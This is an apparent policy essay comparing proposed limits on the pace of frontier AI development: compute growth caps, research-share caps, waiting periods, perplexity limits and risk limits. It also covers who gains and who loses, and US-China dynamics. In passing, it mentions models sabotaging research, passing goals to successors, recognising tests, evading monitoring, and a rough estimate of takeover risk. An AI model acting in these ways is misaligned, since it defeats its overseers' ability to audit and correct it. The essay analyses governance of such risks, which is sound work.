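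### Could a broader cap cover these routes?

A government could limit a company's total compute, including what its customers use. That would close most of the lawful routes around the cap, but it would restrict ordinary users, including hospitals and schools, as well as research. If total compute could only double each year while chip capacity grew 2.6-fold, about 23 percent of all capacity would be idle after one year and 41 percent after two. A company short of compute would probably give priority to the customers who paid most.

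Limiting inference would require more surveillance. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the size of pre-training kept the burden on a few large companies and away from users. Inference can run in many ordinary data centers, so a regulator limiting it would need records from far more companies, and possibly information about what their customers were doing.

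Narrower additions to the cap would be much less burdensome. If it also counted post-training and the inference that generates training data, it would cover reinforcement learning and repeated distillation without affecting any customer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty goes further and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, compared with 10²⁴ for whole runs. A limit on the share of compute used for research would cover experiments too. None of these would stop a customer from paying for a million attempts at one problem, but a provider can see unusually large requests and could check what they are for. Such checks would be far less intrusive than rationing everyone's use, though they wouldn't work for open models that people run on their own chips.

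## How does the cap compare with the other speed limits proposed in 2026?

A growth cap on the largest training run leaves experiments, AI-assisted research and better training methods unrestricted. The other speed limits that companies and researchers proposed in 2026 mostly target those gaps. They would limit how a company divides its compute, how soon a new model may help build the next one, how well a model may predict text, or how much risk a company may take. None includes a yearly growth factor for compute.

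### Capping the share of compute used for capabilities research

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested several rules for American developers. Under one, each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would amount to a pause, because no compute would be left for training.

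The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, and many experiments serve both purposes. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would pay for all the computing and then share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the research less relevant to real systems. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, allowing some exceptions to publication, and moving to 25 percent only if the arrangement produces more safety progress than capabilities progress. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise they could have an outside firm produce training material and count it as customer use.

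A simpler version followed in November, when Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies spend at most 15 percent of their compute on capabilities research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems doing AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

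To make the cap enforceable, companies would publish verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, hours and purpose. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job would count as capabilities work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also helped safety. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. The auditor would have to confirm that the company had described the visible jobs accurately and was not running other jobs on hidden chips.

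Larsen and Dean give an illustrative disclosure in which 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to customers. A 15 percent cap on that research would immediately cut the company's capabilities compute by a factor of 4.3. Capabilities compute could then grow as fast as the company's total compute. If the total grew three- to fourfold a year, capabilities compute would return to its old level in 13 to 16 months.

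A growth cap has less effect than the share cap at first, but more later. If the cap let training compute grow by a factor of 1.58 a year, the largest permitted run would take about 17 months to fall 4.3-fold behind growth of 4.5 times a year, and the gap would keep widening. The share cap is therefore better against a danger expected next year, and the growth cap is better against one several years away.

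The two rules also affect different work. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same were true of the company in the example, its final runs would use about 6 percent of all its compute. Under a 15 percent cap, it could keep those runs at full size by cutting experiments and other capabilities work from 58 percent of its compute to 9 percent. So a share cap might not shrink the largest run, but it would severely restrict the search for better methods, which a cap on the largest run does not limit.

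A share cap would probably benefit customers at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capabilities work to about 20 percent raises the customers' share from 19 to 51 percent, which should mean lower prices or more generous usage limits on existing models. But customers would wait longer for better models. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant share cap delays progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, but extra time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and the models are good enough to help with safety research.

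### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

The AI Futures Project also proposed in August that only models at least nine months old be allowed to carry out or assist AI research. In its modeling, this rule leads to faster progress than the compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. That makes sense, because losing the newest model slows a laboratory only a little while people do most of the research, but a great deal once AI does it. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object, since the rule would have little effect if they were right.

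A wait also has the more specific safety benefit of delaying by nine months any chance a model has to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Meanwhile, the public would be using models that the company's own researchers could not yet use for this work, so outsiders would have some warning.

Amodei's November outline for legislation, reproduced by Lifland, includes a shorter version as the fourth of its five principles. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He wants to draw a line between these extremes with a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly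 greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These waits would delay progress by somewhat more than their own length because they recur with each new model. Lifland estimated the delay to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence.

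| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All of the estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The wording "significantly greater capabilities" could exempt small updates, which might let a developer improve its research model in steps that never trigger the wait.

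Häggström reaches a similar figure with a much cruder calculation. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees from its competitors.

A waiting period doesn't restrict human researchers, older models or the size of the next training run. It does little harm to customers, since they can use a new model straight away.

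Anthropic separately postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This delay of at least six weeks resembles a growth cap more closely than the 14-day wait does, because it holds back training while research continues. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

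### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pre-training, and that developers should compare their progress on it with a shared measure. If L is the average loss per token, then

perplexity = eᴸ

and log-perplexity is simply L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. That corresponds to a log-perplexity of about 0.69. A lower number means better prediction.

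Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. In these fits, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

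OpenAI's models kept improving during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, whose work on inference scaling the previous section used, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test dataset is small.

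*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models to get better at recognizing tests and harder to audit. So he wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A developer would go from 0.7 to 0.68 in just under seven weeks at the recent rate, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

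OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, called for shared limits on superintelligence. Altman added that these limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which would stop developers at a stated level, but it doesn't stop anyone until developers agree on the level and the milestone.

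Pachocki listed four problems with perplexity himself:

- Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare.
- Perplexity isn't tied to any test that developers could act on.
- It leaves out progress made after pre-training.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest value that a perfect predictor could reach.

Log-perplexity is hard to compare across models partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the models' log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.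 Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that an adjustment was easy.

Progress after pre-training is a much more serious problem for a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed the data, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. One of his comparisons is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

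Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A growth cap on pre-training alone would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, but a cap that counted post-training would not, or at least not as much, because reinforcement learning would use up part of the allowance.

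Developers could also make a model's perplexity look worse with very little effort. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or be unable to say whether an unusual training objective counted as cheating. Compute is harder to disguise, because hiding a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP means hiding a very large number of chips.

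Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit, though they prefer other rules. They worry mainly that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the company couldn't use yet. Rivals could steal these methods, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. They also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They accept that almost every slowdown stores up unused progress, so they consider a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

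### Limits on assessed risk

Compute, waiting time and perplexity are all proxies for risk, which is what most supporters of pacing want to reduce. In August, the AI Futures Project thought the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a threshold, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

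That figure comes from a rough calculation. Suppose it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. The AI Futures Project supposes that good rules could reduce this to about 40 percent without letting China overtake. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total is

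1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent

The threshold is far higher than those in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also shares a weakness with a growth cap, because the permitted total keeps rising with time. If slower development stretched the same period to three years, a 1 percent monthly limit would allow a total risk of 66 percent, so the government would have to lower the threshold as the period lengthened.

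This approach is attractive because it rewards precautions that a compute rule ignores. A company could earn permission to continue by choosing a safer but less efficient design, paying for better monitoring, or withdrawing a model caught trying to influence its successor. Under a growth cap, a careful developer and a reckless one get the same allowance if they start with the same amount of training compute.

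But the estimates would be subjective, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. A hostile government could also use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a formula that applies equally to every company. By December, Lifland and his colleagues had come to oppose risk-based pacing for now and preferred caps on research compute.

By contrast, Amodei sees less promise in compute caps, according to Lifland, than in "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching safety improvements. Amodei's outline would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The last of his five principles is pacing the frontier.

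A risk limit would affect users unpredictably. It might not delay a safe model at all, but it might suddenly remove a product they already depended on.

### The limits side by side

The delays in the table can't be ranked precisely, because they refer to different milestones. The figures for the share cap and the waiting periods also come from people at the AI Futures Project or from users of its model, which assumes a fast takeoff. There is no comparable estimate for a growth cap, so the table uses the range from the section on algorithms.

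| Limit | What it restricts | Estimated delay | What escapes | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cap of 1.58 | Compute in the largest run | 6 months to 2 years for a hundredfold gain in effective compute | Experiments, better methods, inference | Better models arrive later and cost more to run |
| 15 percent share cap | Compute for all capabilities research | About a year | Growth in total compute, ideas that need few experiments | Better models arrive later, but existing ones get more compute |
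| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of new models in AI research | 2 to 5 months, depending on the milestone | Human research, older models, larger runs | Very low |
| Perplexity limit | Prediction error after pre-training | Until developers meet the milestone | Post-training, inference, unused methods | Better pre-trained models arrive later |
| Risk limit | Assessors' estimate of danger | Depends on the estimates | Risks the assessors miss | Unpredictable, including sudden withdrawals |

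The growth cap and the waiting period are the easiest to define, although an auditor enforcing a wait must still decide which activity counts as AI research. Under a share cap, the auditor must make that decision for every job on every chip. The perplexity limit requires a shared test and someone to judge cheating, and Pachocki doesn't say who that would be.

### Which limits could work with a growth cap?

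These proposals contain little about a yearly growth factor, and their discussion of training compute mostly counts against relying on it alone. Larsen and Dean list training compute among the inputs a pacing rule could reduce, along with experiments and labor, but chose to limit the share of compute for all capabilities research. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing research produces a "software overhang", a stock of unused methods that could cause a sudden burst of progress. A METR commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

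These are objections to a narrow growth cap, and combining it with a share cap would answer most of them. A share cap restricts experiments, but a company can escape it over time by buying more chips. A growth factor would close that route. If total compute grows by a factor of h each year and the regulator wants capabilities compute to grow only by a factor of g, the permitted share after t years is

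s(t) = s₀ · (g/h)ᵗ

If the share starts at 15 percent and total compute triples each year while capabilities compute doubles, the permitted share falls to 10 percent after one year and 4.4 percent after three. Customers could use the rest, so the rule wouldn't leave chips idle, as a limit on a company's total compute might. The rule also resembles OpenAI's February 2023 suggestion, if read broadly as a limit on the growth of all the compute used to create new models. However, somebody would have to classify the company's work, whereas a cap on the largest run requires only a count of operations. The verified disclosures would be useful in either case, since Lifland argues that inspectors need them even to check that nobody is training a forbidden model on hidden chips.

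A waiting period is simple to add because it doesn't change the compute count. It would slow the research done by AI systems, which is the part of progress that a growth cap restrains least. A wait of 60 to 90 days would help only a little, so a regulator that expected AI to take over most research soon would need a wait closer to nine months.

Perplexity would be more useful for adjusting the growth factor than as a second ceiling. If loss began to fall much faster while training compute grew at the permitted rate, the regulator would know that better methods were offsetting the cap and could lower the factor. Kaplan also wants developers to track three things that loss misses: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

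Converting a fall in loss into a new growth factor would be difficult, though, because the floor is unknown. Suppose log-perplexity drops from 0.75 to 0.73. With the exponent of 0.18 from the Chinchilla fit, the drop equals a 2.2-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.60, but a 17-fold increase if it is 0.70. A regulator could safely treat a faster fall as a warning, but would need other evidence to decide how far to cut the growth factor.

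A growth cap could depend on a risk assessment, so that the permitted training run grows each year only if assessors find the previous generation of models safe enough. Pachocki's monitoring milestone could serve the same purpose with less guesswork, if developers can agree on a milestone specific enough that they could tell if it had not been met.

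## Who would gain and who would lose?

A growth cap would save the leading developers a lot of money and keep their current models competitive for longer, but it would stop them from using their wealth to widen their lead. Chipmakers, customers and governments also have mixed interests, which often depend more on how the rule works than on how much growth it allows.

### Developers

Suppose a developer trains one large model a year and this year's run costs $1 billion. If the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the recent trend in Epoch AI's data, the next three runs will cost about $59 billion in total. If a cap limited compute growth to 1.58-fold a year, they would cost about $3.4 billion, because better chips would supply most of the permitted growth. The real saving would be smaller, since few companies could raise $59 billion. The cap also wouldn't reduce spending on experiments. But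 no developer can safely make this saving alone, because a rival might train a bigger model.

In return, the leader would lose some of the benefit of having more money than its rivals. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Without a cap, it could spend part of that money on a training run that poorer rivals can't match, an advantage that a cap would greatly reduce.

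A cap would also favor developers with good methods over developers with many chips. Elon Musk's company relied on scale for Grok 4, so a cap would take away its main strength. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown anyway. His endorsement is slightly better evidence of real concern than one from a company the cap would help, though agreeing with an essay doesn't commit him to anything.

A developer behind the leader could catch up if they shared one limit. Separate limits for each developer would keep it behind for as long as the cap lasted, but would also protect it from a sudden leap by the leader.

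Open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, mostly train below the frontier. A shared limit would leave them room to catch up, and more customers would choose a free model if it were nearly as good as the best paid model. However, some of these developers improve their models by training on the leaders' output, and they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Governments might also worry more about open-weight models as the gap to the frontier narrowed, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

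### Chipmakers, investors and customers

Chipmakers would probably lose little from a cap that covered only final training runs. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, these runs use about 6 percent of compute, so the company would still need about 94 percent of its chips even if a cap eliminated them. It might need more chips than before, because making up for smaller training runs takes much more inference.

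The loss of expected future demand could be much larger. If the company's largest runs grew fivefold a year while its total compute grew 2.6-fold, final training would use more than 40 percent of its compute within three years. Under a cap, chipmakers and cloud companies that had expanded to meet that demand would need other buyers.

Under a limit on all capabilities research, companies would find out much sooner whether inference can absorb the spare chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers would get about 2.7 times as much compute. If the company had to cut prices by more than 63 percent to sell all of it, its revenue from customers would fall. Customers would benefit from the lower prices while they waited for better models.

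*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed AI risks as overblown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which rents out computing power on a huge scale, nevertheless indicated support for Amodei's call. Under a cap, Microsoft could sell more inference and would have more time to improve its own models, so his support doesn't clearly go against the company's interests.

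Investors in AI developers would save on training but might lose some of the growth they paid for. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A valuation that high presumably depends on much better models.

| Group | Main gain from a cap on the largest run | Main loss | Version it would probably prefer |
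|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Cheaper runs and a longer life for current models | The chance to widen its lead | Separate limits |
| Follower | Time to catch up, under a shared limit | The chance to overtake with one huge run | A shared limit |
| Open-weight developer | A smaller gap to the frontier | Better models to learn from | A shared limit with little paperwork |
| Chipmakers and cloud companies | More demand for inference | Orders for ever larger training clusters | No cap, or one that leaves inference alone |
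| Customers | More computing power for existing models | Earlier access to better models | A cap that leaves inference alone |
| Governments without a leading developer | Time to write laws and adapt | Earlier benefits in medicine and industry | A shared international limit |

### Is a growth cap a cartel in disguise?

In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to sell less, and the shortage lets them all charge more. Each member could earn even more by secretly selling extra while the others kept to the agreement, so a cartel needs a way to catch cheats.

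A growth cap would slow how quickly developers improve their products, but it wouldn't limit how many answers they could sell. They would also save the money they now spend trying to outdo each other. American cigarette makers benefited in a similar way when Congress banned their television and radio advertising, starting in 1971. Much of that advertising had served to win smokers from rival brands, so when it ended for everyone, the companies spent less and their profits rose.

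People who worry about safety describe the same incentives. Each developer would like to slow down but fears losing to the others, so developers need a shared rule, inspections and penalties. In September Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can read that as an admission that the companies would lose nothing, though supporters can reply that companies are unlikely to agree to a slowdown on any other terms.

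Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an early leader was seeking rules to hold back newer rivals. He also argued that slowing down protects the companies from lawsuits, because they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is probably right about liability, but that isn't a reason to oppose a slowdown. Liability law exists to make companies pay for the harm they cause, and a company that becomes more careful to avoid paying is responding as lawmakers intended.

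Trump made nearly the opposite argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the warnings a hoax. If regulation would bankrupt the leading companies, it couldn't also protect their lead. But industry leaders have supported regulation before. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and smaller rivals complained that the law's advertising limits would lock in Philip Morris's position.

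Other critics use "regulatory capture" to mean that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, predicts this for rules under which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. With a published growth factor, companies would have less to persuade auditors of. It would not protect against the kind of capture Sacks describes, however, and with separate limits it could make that kind worse.

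Economists call the alliances that often produce regulation "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. The bootleggers' motives were a reason to read the details of a ban carefully, though they didn't show whether it was a good idea.

Some evidence could still distinguish self-interest from concern about safety. A company that mainly wants to protect its position would support a cap while it was ahead and lose interest when it fell behind. It would prefer separate limits, high fixed costs for newcomers, and an enforcer it could influence. A company worried about safety would accept a shared limit even if that meant losing the lead, inspectors with the power to fine it, and some delay before its rivals agreed to anything. A leading company's choice between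 shared and separate limits would be especially revealing, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly which it would accept.

### What have the companies done?

OpenAI's record on computing fits badly with its February 2023 suggestion. A year later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand global chipmaking capacity, around ten times the industry's 2023 sales. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. That November, Altman said the company's computing commitments totaled about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

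These plans don't strictly contradict a growth cap. OpenAI had suggested limiting the compute used to create new models, and it could use extra chips to serve customers. But OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that an early start might be safer because there would be less compute overhang, and expanding the chip supply weakens that argument. If a cap limits growth to 1.58-fold a year while usable capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest possible run after five years is about 10 times the largest permitted one. If new factories raise capacity growth to threefold a year, the largest possible run is about 25 times the permitted one.

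Defenders of the plan can argue that chips are less dangerous if companies use them as they arrive, because progress then stays gradual and developers see problems early. That argument is reasonable without a cap, but it doesn't help under the agreement OpenAI suggested in 2023, because chips would pile up faster than developers could use them for training. The suggestion seems to have had little influence on OpenAI's investments, which also give the company a financial reason to resist any limit on total compute.

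OpenAI has since postponed its own share offering. According to Basu, Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The postponement spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but large private investors also expect growth. Basu adds that on the day of Altman's keynote at OpenAI's September developer conference, *The New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had dismissed insiders' safety concerns months before its models first broke into other organizations' computers.

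Anthropic has described its sacrifices more fully. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no security incident forced it to. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

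Amodei has measured the loss from the delay in time rather than dollars. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. A growth cap would cause a much longer delay. If the largest run would otherwise grow 4.5 times a year, a cap of 1.58 times a year would put it six weeks behind after only about two months, and the gap would keep widening.

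Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, which a company interested only in joint profits would have little reason to do. But some of the measures also serve its commercial interests, because better security protects its most valuable property from theft and better classifiers reduce its exposure to lawsuits.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. They had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Shareholders may have expected lower spending, or a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals, or they may have trusted the company more. One day's trading can't separate these explanations from the effects of other news, but it suggests that six weeks cost shareholders less than Amodei's description implies.

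### Should the companies set their own pace?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere about the risks but puts his commercial ambitions first. He points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." He argues that every part of Amodei's September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Karpf's most detailed objection is to the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors governments place in banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that if evaluators earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they worked beside, the good ones would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the industry's funders matched Anthropic's salaries, the evaluators would depend on people with a stake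 in the industry's success. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

A growth cap run by the companies themselves would have the same problem. Counting operations takes less judgment than assessing a model's safety, but an underpaid auditor who hopes to work for the developer would still have a reason to accept a doubtful count.

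Amodei's November essay answers part of this by asking for a law that requires testing by government agencies or organizations they license, rather than trusting the industry to regulate itself. He also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, although an industry leader would usually find a single national standard more convenient. To the charge that he favors his own company, he replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". But he admits to a conflict, because he thinks a company has the most influence in moving others toward safer practices when it is ahead, and being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

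That argument gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its shareholders want anyway, so it can't show whether the company is sincere. Altman has also said he would welcome a federal framework, according to ABC News. Karpf makes the better case about who should enforce a cap. Both companies now say they would accept a law, and their motives would matter much less under a regulator with its own budget and the power to fine them.

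### What would Washington and Beijing want?

The White House mainly fears losing to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said the day after Amodei's September essay. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails but didn't describe any. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted safety measures, as long as America kept its edge. But the administration will intervene when it sees a security threat. In June it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export controls because there was no law specific to AI safety.

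Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping China behind. He demands that Washington refuse to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and that it crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials responded to these demands. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

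China has not rejected AI safety as such. Castillo and Chan also report that the head of its Ministry of State Security called for a system to manage AI security risks, and that Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI. Chinese developers have said less about pacing than about chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a summit in Seoul that year, Zhipu, now Z.ai, and other companies promised not to develop models if they couldn't keep the risks below set thresholds. A Chinese company might therefore accept a safety condition more readily than a rule that kept it behind its American competitors.

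The United States leads in computing power, so whether China could catch up under a cap depends on whether the limit is shared or national. In 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Suppose the largest possible training runs differ by the same ratio, and China's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. Under a shared limit that starts at America's largest run and grows 1.58-fold a year, China could grow freely until it caught up in about three and a half years. If export controls held its growth to twofold a year, catching up would take almost seven years. Separate national limits growing at the same rate would preserve the five-to-one ratio indefinitely.

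So China should prefer a shared limit, and the United States should prefer separate ones. But a shared limit would help China less than it appears to, because the United States would keep its spare chips. If American capacity also grew 2.5-fold a year and the agreement collapsed after three years, American developers could immediately start runs four times the permitted size, while China would not yet have reached the limit. That reserve would make the agreement safer for the United States and give China a reason to demand inspections of American data centers.

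The United States may be able to start a cap without China. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and fewer secrets worth stealing. That is plausible for Chinese companies that copy American ones, but much less so for those that find their own methods. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, a far smaller lead than the one in chips might suggest. A growth cap that applied only to American companies could eliminate that lead within two years, even if Chinese developers slowed somewhat.

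### Which coalitions form around which limits?

Leicht thinks the argument about China is losing power in Washington. He expects Congress and the executive branch to become willing to constrain AI progress whether or not China agrees, because the American lead is large and rapid progress will frighten politicians. Trump's remarks in September suggest otherwise, but the brief ban in June is closer to Leicht's prediction.

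Leicht separates three kinds of pacing because each has its own politics. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into improving AI. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. He wants to combine all three in sequence.

Input limits have the broadest support because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move some of its compute from research to serving users, and Leicht notes the cynical explanation that Meta is better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Sacks also likes the idea of spending more compute on great products and less on self-improving AI that people might fail to control. Safety advocates can support the same shift because it slows research. This is a bootleggers-and-Baptists alliance between those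 who support limits on principle and those who would profit from them, several of whom own data centers.

A growth cap is an input limit, but it might not hold that alliance together. Zuckerberg and Sacks were talking about how companies divide their compute, and a company can change that division to suit its business. A legal cap would still apply when a bigger training run became profitable again, and Sacks objects to making companies ask permission. Leicht also warns that input limits are fairly easy to game, so supporters who wanted a real slowdown would soon ask for inspectors, and companies that had joined for commercial reasons might leave.

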